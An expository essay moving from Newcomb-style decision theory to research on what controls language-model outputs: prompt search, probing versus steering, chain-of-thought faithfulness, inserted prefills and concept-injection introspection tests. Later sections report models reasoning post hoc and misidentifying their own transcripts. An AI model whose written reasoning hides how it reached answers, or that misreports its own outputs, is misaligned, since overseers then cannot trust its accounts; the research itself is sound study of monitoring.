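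People who take one box do get richer, and Lewis's 1981 paper "Why Ain'cha Rich?" takes its title from that retort. Causal theorists reply that the two groups were offered different things. People who take one box nearly always had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while people who take both nearly always had a choice between nothing and $1,000, so taking both boxes would have paid $1,000 more in either case. As Yudkowsky and Soares summarise him, James Joyce concludes that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that we shouldn't think less of rational people for doing badly when someone punishes them for being rational.

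Joyce also denied that the theories disagree about how to value outcomes. In a passage that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, he says they differ only about the "epistemic perspective" from which an agent should evaluate its acts. A causal theorist evaluates them in light of the fact that the contents of the box are settled but unknown.

You can still control a prediction before the predictor examines you, because your character can affect what she will predict. A causal theorist would therefore gladly sign a binding contract to take one box, but without a contract would take both boxes when the time comes. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this inconsistency a serious defect in a theory of rational choice. They say Joyce accepts it and regards it as rational.

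Some people have looked for a causal reason to take one box. Suppose the predictor runs a simulation of you so accurate that you can't tell whether you are the simulation. Your choice then has an even chance of causing her to fill the box. If you and the simulation both care only about the real person's money, taking one box is better on average by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. Carlsmith objects that this argument fails if the simulation cares only about itself, and that it doesn't apply to his case of two copies who each want their own money. The predictor might also use your genes instead of simulating you.

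Suppose both boxes are transparent and you can see the $1,000,000. An evidential theorist now takes both boxes, because she already knows the contents and her choice can't be evidence about them. Under functional decision theory, you should still leave the $1,000, because agents who would take it rarely see a full box. This violates a principle William MacAskill proposed in 2019, that someone who is certain what each option pays should take the one that pays most. Yudkowsky and Soares correctly answer that agents who follow their theory end up richer, but the claim that your choice controls what is in the box is much harder to believe when you can already see the money.

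### The smoking lesion

In another standard case, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. Of people with the lesion, 99% get cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. If we also assume that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion, the chance of cancer is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 89.2% for smokers and 10.8% for non-smokers.

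By the evidential calculation, smoking is worth 0.108 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $109,000, and refraining is worth $892,000. But smoking is worth $1,000 more than refraining to everyone, whether or not they have the lesion. The numbers have the same pattern as in Newcomb's problem, but here nearly everyone agrees with the causal theorist. Someone who refrains gives up a pleasure to get better news about the lesion, without changing whether they have it.

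An agent following functional decision theory also smokes. The lesion doesn't compute the agent's decision function, so changing the function's output doesn't change the chance of cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction between the smoking case and Newcomb's problem by pointing out that a causal decision theorist would sign a contract to take one box, because signing makes the box more likely to be full, but would refuse to sign one never to smoke, because signing wouldn't affect the chance of cancer.

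Evidential theorists reply with the *tickle defence*. Suppose the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them a craving. An agent who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion. If 90% of people with the craving have the lesion, and those who give in are no more likely to have it than those who resist, the chance of cancer is 89.2% whether or not the agent smokes. Smoking is then worth $109,000 and refraining $108,000, so the evidential theorist smokes. The craving screens off smoking from cancer, as the air pressure screened off the barometer from the storm.

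The reply works only if agents can observe whatever influences their decisions. If the lesion changes what people want without their noticing, the correlation remains. A version of evidential theory that always screens off such influences may also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as Yudkowsky and Soares note that Ellery Eells's and Richard Jeffrey's versions do. Carlsmith would then lose much of his interest in the theory, because he wants one that recommends taking one box and cooperating with a copy.

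### A letter about termites

Introspection doesn't help at all in an example from Yudkowsky and Soares that Carlsmith finds especially damaging. Your house may have termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An accurate predictor finds out whether it does, and sends you a letter asking for $1,000 if either you have termites or you would pay on receiving the letter, but not both.

If the letter arrives, you have termites if and only if you refuse to pay, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. But suppose 1% of houses have termites, regardless of whether their owners would pay. Owners who would pay get the letter whenever they don't have termites, so they lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average. Owners who would refuse lose an average of $10,000, all from termites.

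The letter is a common effect of the termites and the owner's willingness to pay, like the light at head office that came on when either pump was running. These two causes are independent, but they become correlated once we know the letter arrived. The owner's willingness to pay affects only who gets letters.

Carlsmith suggests a test that helps to separate such cases. Imagine playing Newcomb's problem over and over with toy money, choosing for any reason you like. If the predictor is right every time, it will soon feel as if you can decide what the box contains. Leslie (1991) describes someone who has faced the boxes 20,000 times, often choosing as randomly as possible at the last moment, and has never caught the predictor out. (Leslie adds that the grounds for opening both boxes can still seem as strong as ever.)

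The lesion case does badly on this test. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and you live a million practice lives without smoking in any of them. If you never have the lesion, its frequency is no longer one half, and your choice seems to affect whether you are born with it. If you have it in half of those lives, the correlation between smoking and the lesion has disappeared. Carlsmith suspects that the second outcome is more realistic, and that the same is true for many imperfect predictors and copies. A predictor who guesses from your age might be right 99% of the time about people with $1,000,000 at stake, but useless at predicting someone who is just experimenting.

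He nevertheless thinks the real case depends on whether the correlation holds under the real incentives. This seems right for deciding what to do, but it weakens the claim of control, because the imperfect predictor's guess matches only the choices that people like you usually make, while the copy's whiteboard matches whatever you write.

### Probabilities for a program that can do only one thing

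The copies are not correlated in the statistical sense, although they seem perfectly correlated, as Richens, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, pointed out in an online comment. Two outputs are correlated if P(a,b) differs from P(a)P(b). If one deterministic program always outputs a and the other always outputs b, then P(a,b) and P(a)P(b) both equal 1. Their mutual information is zero because neither output has any uncertainty for the other to remove.

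Two outputs can be correlated only if they vary. Richens imagines two programs that read out the same string of random bits. Their outputs are perfectly correlated, but someone had to generate the string and send it to both, so they have a common cause. The same thing happens if the authorities pick the copies' code at random from a collection in which half the programs send the money. The copies' outputs then share 1 bit of information, which falls to zero once we know which code the authorities picked. Described this way, the copies have a common cause, just as the barometer and the storm do.

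A defender of logical dependence can instead attribute the uncertainty to someone who knows the code but hasn't worked out what it does. That person might give "send" and "take" equal probability. Seeing one copy's choice would then remove 1 bit of uncertainty about the other's, just as a person who sees 7336 on one calculator learns what a second one doing the same calculation will show. The copy itself is in this position while it deliberates. But these probabilities describe ignorance of a mathematical fact, and ordinary probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. The number of bits one copy controls is therefore undefined until someone specifies a probability distribution over what a fixed program might do.

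The evidential theory has trouble here even with a distribution. An agent that is certain it will take one box gives probability zero to taking both, so it can't work out what would be likely if it took both. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, such an agent takes one box whatever it knows about the world, because it has no alternative to compare that with.

### If the program had done otherwise

Functional decision theory avoids conditioning on the choice, but it has to make sense of "if this function had given a different output". If a deterministic program takes the $1,000 on a certain input, it does so by logical necessity, and supposing otherwise is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7337. A commenter on *Can you control the past* considers two copies who both took the $1,000. Because anything follows from a contradiction, you can prove that if you had sent the money, your copy would have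 sent it too and you would have $1,000,000, but also that your copy would still have taken the $1,000 and you would have nothing.

Nesov's agent faces the same problem. If it could prove that it won't output 2, it could also prove that outputting 2 would pay any sum. One solution, from the discussion of his post, is to program the agent to do anything it proves it won't do. As long as its reasoning is consistent, it can never prove that any of its options is impossible. This lets the agent deliberate safely, but it doesn't establish what would have happened if the agent had output 2.

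Yudkowsky and Soares don't solve the problem either. They assume the agent already has a graph of what depends on its function's output, and they say that how to construct such a graph is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They also consider asking what would happen if the agent used a *different* function. This supposition is consistent, but we would still have to say whether the predictor would have modelled the new function or the old one.

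They regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. That comparison works for an agent that hasn't decided yet, but less well for someone who asks afterwards whether one copy controlled the other, because by then they already know what the program does.

The missing graph matters most when the copies aren't identical. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula intervenes on the function's output for one particular set of beliefs and observations. If one copy wears a blue hat and the other a red one, then strictly speaking they are evaluating the function on different inputs. If the code ignores hats, the outputs should change together, but the formula gives that result only if the graph already links them. The consequence can be large, as the title of a later post indicates: "FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners'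 Dilemma". That post belongs to a collection that Heighn (2022) started with *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*.

### Whether to call it control

Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay calls it very misleading to say "control" when one means "correlated". On this view, the copies have no control over each other because the earlier copying fixed what both would do. Carlsmith told a different reader who also objected to the word that he isn't especially attached to it, but likes it because there is a real sense in which you get to choose what your copy writes.

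"Correlated" isn't quite right either, because some correlations give the agent no way to get what it wants. Paying the letter-writer correlates with having no termites, and smoking correlates with cancer, but the agent can't use either correlation. The match between the whiteboards holds whatever you decide to write, and we need a word for correlations that hold in this way.

Still, the claim that one copy controls the other goes further than the theory behind it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both copies' behaviour depends on the function they compute, not that each depends on the other. Nesov, replying to Carlsmith, also prefers to think of the agent as an algorithm that acts through its copies. He adds that the algorithm's choices can determine which copies exist. Suppose there are five numbered rooms, each copy writes the same number on its blackboard, and a room contains a copy only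 if the room's number is within one of the number written. If the algorithm writes 3, rooms 2, 3 and 4 are occupied. If it writes 7, all five are empty. It would be odd to say that a copy in one of the rooms controlled which rooms are occupied, since that copy exists only if the algorithm makes the right choice.

If the controller is the algorithm, though, it isn't a system with an internal state that anyone could set from outside. An engineer can alter either copy but can't change what the algorithm outputs, any more than they can change what two numbers add up to. The copies also fail the standard that ruled out control between entangled particles, which is that one system must at least in principle be usable to change the other, because an outsider can't send a message through them. Logical dependence still matters to a copy that is deciding what to do, since every option it can actually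 take comes with a matching act by the other.

Control through correlation may also be rare. Carlsmith wonders whether being kind today could give someone a weak reason to expect that guards in First World War prison camps were kind too, since they are all human and may decide in similar ways. A commenter replied that causal decision theory works wherever nobody can predict the agent, and that this covers nearly all of history, since nobody in 1916 could copy a person or predict one in the relevant way. Carlsmith had no strong view about how many real cases are exceptions. He had already noted that someone who votes to raise turnout among people who reason alike should first ask how many of them there are, since fewer voters share more unusual reasoning.

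## What controls a language model's output: prompt, weights, activations and sampling

A language model is a program that continues text. It divides the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through the layers of a neural network. The *weights* are the numbers that specify what each layer does. Training sets them, and they usually stay the same afterwards. The *activations* are the numbers that the network computes while processing a particular text. The network uses the final activations to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Some programs always take the most likely token instead, which is called *greedy decoding*.

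Under the causal definition, the prompt, weights, activations and sampling all control the output. Changing any of the first three can change the token probabilities, and changing the random draw can change which token is chosen. The more useful questions are how much each one controls the output, and over what range.

Suppose that after a certain prompt, the network gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" a probability of 30%. Someone who knew the prompt, every weight and every activation would still be uncertain about the next token by

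−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits.

The random draw supplies these 0.88 bits, which no internal state of the network fixes. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 65,536 takes 16 bits if every token is equally likely, so the network has already removed most of the uncertainty. The draw affects the result without choosing it, like someone who presses the lamp's button without looking.

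Now suppose the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and outputs "yes" if the number is below 0.7. A reworded prompt raises that threshold to 0.9. The new wording changes the output only when the number falls between 0.7 and 0.9, which happens 20% of the time. If someone tosses a coin to choose between the two wordings, their choice gives 0.2 bits of information about the output to an observer who knows the number drawn, but only about 0.05 bits to one who doesn't.

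A language model's weights are the same in every conversation with that model, so records of those conversations contain no information about what difference the weights make. But replacing the weights with random numbers would turn the output into nonsense, because they determine how the output depends on the prompt.

### Prompting as a control problem

*Taming AI Bots* (2023) defined a language model as controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text leads to it almost certainly. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues then began the experimental study of prompting as a control problem in *What's the Magic Word?* (2023). They treated the text so far as the system's state and the prompt as the control input, and asked which outputs a short prompt could produce. In tests on Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, they used a search program to look for prompts of up to ten tokens that,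 when placed before a Wikipedia passage, made a chosen token the most likely continuation.

| Token to produce | How often the search found a prompt |
|---|---|
| The token that came next in the passage | At least 97% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model rated most likely | At least 85% |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking | 46% (Falcon-7b) |

In some cases, four prompt tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely tokens into the most likely one. A token's low probability under one prompt therefore doesn't mean that no other prompt can make it likely. The search could have missed prompts that work, so the true success rates may be higher.

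Like empowerment, these rates measure possible control. If prompts can produce any of 64 tokens, which is about 85% of 75, the choice of prompt can carry 6 bits. But a user who can't run the search is like the agent with sixteen buttons and unknown wiring. A suitable prompt may exist, but it may not be one a person would think to write.

Bhargava and colleagues tested only single-token outputs. Longer outputs are harder to control because of the kind of limit Ashby described. With greedy decoding, each prompt leads to one output. A vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows 2¹⁶⁰ ten-token prompts and 2³²⁰ twenty-token texts, so ten-token prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of those texts. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, similarly argue that if a family of tasks is more complex than language can convey, the model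 will be unable to distinguish some of the tasks, and training can't remove the resulting errors.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, extended the counting argument to prompts made of arbitrary vectors of numbers instead of words. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the network can't distinguish vectors that are too close together. With m vectors, the number of outputs it can produce is at most

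(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm),

where d is the number of entries in each vector, r is the largest size the vectors can have and ε is the smallest difference the network registers. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. The length up to which a prompt might reach every text is therefore proportional to m, and beyond it the fraction within reach falls exponentially.

Meyer and colleagues tested this on models with up to 3 billion parameters (another name for weights). They adjusted one to five vectors to make a model reproduce a given text exactly. This usually worked for texts up to a certain length and failed abruptly beyond it. The maximum length was almost exactly proportional to the number of vectors. It was greater for natural text than for random strings, probably because natural text has patterns that the model can use. The most refined version of the theory correctly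 predicted that the limit would grow in proportion to the number of vectors, but put it about 5 to 11 times too high, depending on the model.

A user also wants the particular output they ask for. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked three small models for stories with a given level of formality, which another network scored from 0 to 1. After each attempt, a program reported the score and whether the story was too formal or too informal. They called a model fully controllable if its stories could get within 0.1 of every level from at least 90% of conversation openings. When the first request contained no examples, no model was fully controllable after five attempts. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B was not.

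When given feedback, the models often overshot the requested level of formality instead of settling on it the way a thermostat settles on a temperature. Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones covered more of the range, but in a single reply without examples even the largest missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for a level chosen at random. So a model can produce many levels of formality and still give the user little control over which one they get. The amount of control depends heavily on the task, though. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly accurate when asked for a text of a certain length or for an even or odd number.

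### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers can look for information inside a network by training a *probe*, a simple program that predicts a property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe meets the weakest definition of control, as does a barometer, which predicts storms without causing them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives three reasons why an accurate probe may not have found anything that affects the output. The probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with the property, later layers may not use the information, and a complicated enough probe can succeed by exploiting noise.

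Researchers can find out whether activations control the output only by changing them. In *activation patching*, they copy activations from one run of the network into another. In *steering*, they add a fixed set of numbers to the activations to change the output in a particular way.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared the two approaches on Llama-2-7B, using prompts that named a person and continued "was born in 19". They fitted a probe by ordinary regression to predict the birth year from the activations. The probe defines a *direction*, a weighted combination of activations. They then copied the value along that direction from one person's run into another's and checked whether the predicted decade moved towards the first person's.

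| How they chose the direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error in the decade after copying |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Training directly on the effect of copying | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The errors are averages of squared differences. The direction that predicted the birth year best had no useful effect on the output, since the error was 13.7 with or without copying. The direction that changed the output best was about ten times worse at prediction.

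The explanation starts from the weight that regression gives to each independent component of the activations,

w = covariance with the birth year / (variance of the component + penalty).

Suppose the network uses a component with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with birth year. Without a penalty, its weight is 0.5. Another component is unrelated to birth year and has a variance of only 0.0001. In a sample of 8,000 people, chance will typically give it a covariance of about 0.0001, and so a weight of about 1, twice that of the first. A penalty of 0.01 reduces the unrelated component's weight to about 0.01 and leaves the other almost unchanged. Thousands of such unrelated components can dominate the probe's direction.

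Emneby and colleagues fitted and tested the probe on the same people, which inflates its measured accuracy. But they found the same pattern in a small network for which they could list every possible input up to a certain length, so sampling errors can't fully explain it.

The gap between prediction and steering also appears in newer models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) studied the truth of answers and the sentiment of reviews in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for prediction was not the best for steering.

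In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke the activations of Gemma-2-9B down into thousands of features and removed some of them while the model answered true-or-false questions under an instruction to deceive. Removing features that mattered to both a truth probe and the model's output reversed up to 27% of the answers. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe reversed 6%, and removing random ones reversed 1%. However, when they chose the features using half of the data and tested them on the other half, the first two figures were 12% and 8.5%, so the original 27% and 6% probably overstate the difference.

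Activations can also control the output without being easy to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the activations for the objects could change the count, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately, but patching had little effect. By contrast, in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone and Ettorre (2026) found a single direction that both predicted which of two formats a model would use and switched the format when they added it to the activations.

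### States the network never reaches by itself

Changing activations can put a network in a state that no prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network has two activations, and its natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). If a researcher copies the first activation from a run at (1, 0) into a run at (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues tested three common intervention methods and found that all three moved activations away from their natural values.

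This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a pathway that is normally dormant. Similarly, if an electrician tested a switch with ten thousand volts, a spark might jump a gap that ordinary current never crosses and light a lamp as predicted, even though the electrician was wrong about the wiring.

According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can succeed through a dormant pathway, and Wu and colleagues disputed that this is common in practice. The paper tests methods for detecting misleading interventions by adding artificial pathways to a trained network, so that the misleading interventions are known in advance.

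The objection applies more to claims about what the network ordinarily does than to claims about what someone can make it do. If an unnatural activation reliably changes the output, anyone who can set it has some control over the output. To show that the activation also controls the output in ordinary use, researchers need more than one kind of test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking that patching the activation restores a behaviour, that removing it destroys the behaviour, and that both results hold for new examples.

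### Does the written reasoning control the answer?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The program running the model feeds each token back into the network, so the reasoning could control the answer. But the question alone might determine the answer, in which case the reasoning would accompany the answer without causing it. Researchers can test this by editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

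Random sampling complicates these tests. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, two runs with the same reasoning will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A different answer after a single edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit mattered, and it is better to compare the probabilities of the answers. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) does this for models with between 1.5 billion and a trillion parameters. It changes the numbers in a reasoning step by up to 3, or deletes the step if it contains no numbers, and measures how much the model's confidence in its answer changes.

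In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of the answer after each step of the reasoning. In several model families, they found that early guesses changed until the model reached a "commitment boundary", often in a single step. Further steps didn't change the answer or its probability. Stopping the reasoning at the boundary shortened it by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance.

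These results suggest that the model often doesn't need the later part of its reasoning. The earlier part may matter, since the guesses were still changing there. The later part may also have some control over the answer even when it isn't needed, because a model that would have answered correctly without its last step might answer wrongly if someone rewrote that step to contain a mistake.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses both kinds of test. It replaces all the reasoning with an ellipsis, or inserts a mistake that implies the opposite answer, and concludes that models often reason *post hoc* on its tasks, meaning that they reach the answer before writing the reasoning. However, an unchanged answer has other possible explanations. When the reasoning is missing, the model may work out the answer directly, like the gunman in reserve. When the reasoning contains a mistake,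 the model may correct it. Just as a good thermostat hides the effect of an open window, a model that consistently corrected mistakes would give the same answer after every such edit because it was processing the text closely.

Testing one step at a time can similarly miss steps that control the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that after an edit to a single important step, the model could still recover the correct answer from the others. Researchers have to remove the steps together to find out whether they control the answer.

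A changed answer is stronger evidence, because if changing the text reliably changes the probabilities of the answers, the text controls the answer to that extent. The tests give evidence of this kind of control for some of the reasoning, but they don't justify assuming that a model reached its answer by the steps it wrote down.

### The network or the character

"The model" can mean either the network with its weights or the character whose words the network produces. The same weights can produce a polite assistant in one conversation and a pirate in another. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a view in which the network is a simulator that can take on many roles. A newer account, the *persona selection model*, adds that training privileges one role, the helpful assistant, over the rest. *Where is the Mind?* also suggests that characters correspond to stable regions in the space of possible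 activations, so a character would be a pattern in what the network computes.

Assigning a character to a language model affects the text it writes. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a program given only the models' text identified which of 43 characters a model had been assigned 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance. It also did much better than chance on each model's output separately, so it wasn't only detecting differences between models.

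The network's own tendencies still matter. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play characters from books and scripts, and compared each decision with what the same model did without the character. In three out of four cases, the model's default was already something the character would accept. Where the two differed, the default was more cautious. Even when the default was acceptable, the character could have affected which of several acceptable actions the model took. Removing the character also may not isolate the network's own tendencies, because if the persona selection model is right, another character, the assistant, probably remains.

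The assistant character and the network can both control the output, just as an intention and the neurons that realise it can both control an action. But the network has a wider range of possible outputs. It could have insulted a user if any prompt would have produced the insult, including one that replaced the assistant with a ruder character, whereas the assistant could have done so only if some prompt would have produced the insult while leaving the assistant in place.

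## Whether a language model directs and recognises its own outputs

Under the causal definition, a language model's activations control what it writes. To regulate its writing, a model would also have to sense what it controls and correct it. A model can sense the text it has written, which returns to it as input. Whether it can sense its internal state is harder to establish, because it has learned from human writing how people describe their thoughts and could produce similar descriptions whatever was happening inside it.

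### Recovering from inserted text

Researchers can write the beginning of a model's reply, or a whole earlier reply, and have the model continue as if it had written the text itself. This inserted text, called a *prefill*, is a disturbance to a model that regulates what it writes.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models low-stakes questions, such as whether they would choose indie games or blockbusters. They kept the questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings and inserted text arguing for the other option. When they put this text in Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning, the model moved away from the inserted position 48.6% of the time.

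In every model, the odds of moving away from the inserted position were at least 6.5 times higher when it opposed the model's usual choice than when it agreed with it, so the models weren't simply contradicting whatever came before. Powers's test for control is designed to detect this pattern, but the pattern doesn't require introspection, because the question is still in the text and the model can answer it afresh.

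Wang and colleagues also asked the models whether someone had inserted any of their earlier text. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of the opposing insertions, depending on where they were, and never said that text it had written was inserted. When asked in the most effective way, it recognised 95% of insertions in its reasoning. But whether a model recognised an insertion often didn't match whether it resisted it.

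| Where the inserted text was | Recognised but followed | Resisted but not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| At the start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| In an earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

So a model can correct its course without being able to report that anything pushed it, and can report the push without correcting for it. Models also recognise their own outputs partly from superficial cues. In one test on longer transcripts, the evaluation software had added hidden formatting tags to another model's messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason to think the messages weren't its own. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all the coding transcripts it saw, including most of the successful ones it had written.

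### Certainty about its own text

A model's token probabilities can show that it treats its own text differently, without anyone asking it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of models' next-token probabilities on different texts. In models that had gone through *post-training*, the later training stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the entropy was three to four times lower on the model's own text than on other text.

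To check whether the effect arises because some models write more predictable text than others, G. and Lindsey had five models answer the same 20 prompts and then process one another's answers. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model's text were simply easier to predict, all five would have had their lowest entropy on that text. The effect was absent in the smallest models and grew with model size.

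G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to activations that track how unexpected the latest token was, given the model's earlier prediction. Changing these activations changed how certain the model's prediction of the next token was. This is a form of feedback, but it amplifies deviations instead of opposing them as a thermostat does. Even before post-training, a model's predictions became more certain as it generated text if it sampled mostly high-probability tokens, and less certain if the sampling gave low-probability tokens more of a chance.

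G. and Lindsey found that a model uses a different mechanism, active only immediately before the answer, when asked directly whether someone else inserted words into its output. A model's token probabilities can therefore reflect whether it wrote a text even if its answers don't.

### Four conditions for introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions that a model's description of its internal state must meet to count as introspective.

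1. **Accuracy.** The description is true.
2. **Grounding.** The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. **Internality.** This dependence doesn't run through text the model has already written.
4. **Metacognitive representation.** The model internally represents the fact that it is in the state before reporting it, and doesn't just turn the state into words.

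If a model describes itself as a neural network because it was trained to, its description is accurate but not grounded. A model that notices its last three replies were all about bread and concludes that something is wrong fails the third condition.

The fourth condition is the hardest to test. Suppose a researcher stimulates activations that make a model likely to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model might begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because the stimulation made that word the likeliest. Lindsey therefore asks questions that can't be answered just by naming the stimulated concept, such as whether the model notices an unexpected thought. Lindsey considers the results indirect evidence for the fourth condition, not a demonstration of it.

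### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey derived a set of activations for a concept by recording a model's activations when it was asked to talk about a word, then subtracting the average for other words. In the main experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added the activations for a word such as "dust" while the model processed and answered the question. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported detecting a thought before mentioning the word, and then named the concept correctly.

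Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect one. (This is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.)

Suppose half of all trials contain an injection, and a model says yes in 20% of those trials and never in the others. A yes proves there was an injection, but a no only lowers the probability of one from 50% to 44%. On average, the answer carries about 0.11 bits of information about whether there was an injection, out of a possible 1 bit.

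In some failures, the injected concept still controlled the model's words. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model denied detecting anything but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

Lindsey ruled out some simple explanations. The same injections didn't produce more yeses to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so they hadn't just made the model more likely to say yes to anything. The model also noticed random activations less readily than those for real concepts, detecting them in only 9 of 100 trials even when they were much stronger. But the ability depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

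*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reproduced the main result in two models with public weights, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B, with no false alarms under several prompts. Before post-training, Gemma3-27B claimed to detect a thought on roughly 40% of trials whether or not one had been injected, so its answers carried almost no information. The paper traces detection to activations that respond to the injection and suppress later activations that would otherwise produce a default "no". Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

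The models may also detect more than they report. When the researchers removed a pattern of activations associated with refusing requests, Gemma3-27B's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They argue that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which suppresses true reports as well as false ones.

### Finding where the change is

In these experiments, another language model judged the written replies. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided this by giving models a multiple-choice question. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens in the prompt, or at none, and the model had to answer with the affected token's label or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't draw on anything it had already written.

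| Model | Correct position when there was an injection | "None" when there wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

A random choice among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The models' figures are for favourable cases, because Zou and colleagues used the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. Accuracy also varied widely around the averages. When the labels were digits in a shuffled order, LLaMA-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time.

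The researchers found two groups of *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one token's position to another. One group, in the middle layers, affects whether the model reports a position at all. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the model answered "none" more often. The other group, one or two heads in a later layer, affects which position the model reports. When they pointed these heads at a different token, that token's label became the most common answer. The text was the same throughout, so the model's report depends on internal signals that researchers can set, as grounding requires.

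### An injection or just something odd?

In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state was unusual on every trial with an injection, so its answers can't show whether it detected the injection or the unusual state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) separated the two in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but did not alter its activations.

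Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original two kinds of trial, but they also often reported an injection on the third kind. When Singh and colleagues let the models choose between an injection, a manipulative prompt and neither, the models couldn't reliably tell an injection from a manipulative prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting only that something is irregular.

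This is a serious objection to describing the ability as awareness of interventions, but not to the claim that models can detect changes in their activations. A model can still detect those changes even if it also responds to odd text. Singh and colleagues themselves note that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. A control experiment by Zou and colleagues also suggests that odd text isn't always enough to trigger detection. When they put the concept's name in the prompt at one of the ten positions, instead of injecting the concept, the models rarely picked out that position.

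The confusion still limits what a model could do with the information. A model can counter a manipulative prompt by ignoring part of it, but that wouldn't help if someone had changed its activations. A regulator that can't distinguish the two disturbances has to respond to both the same way.

### Whether the model meant to say it

Another of Lindsey's experiments combined prefills with injections. Lindsey gave the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. Models usually replied that it was an accident.

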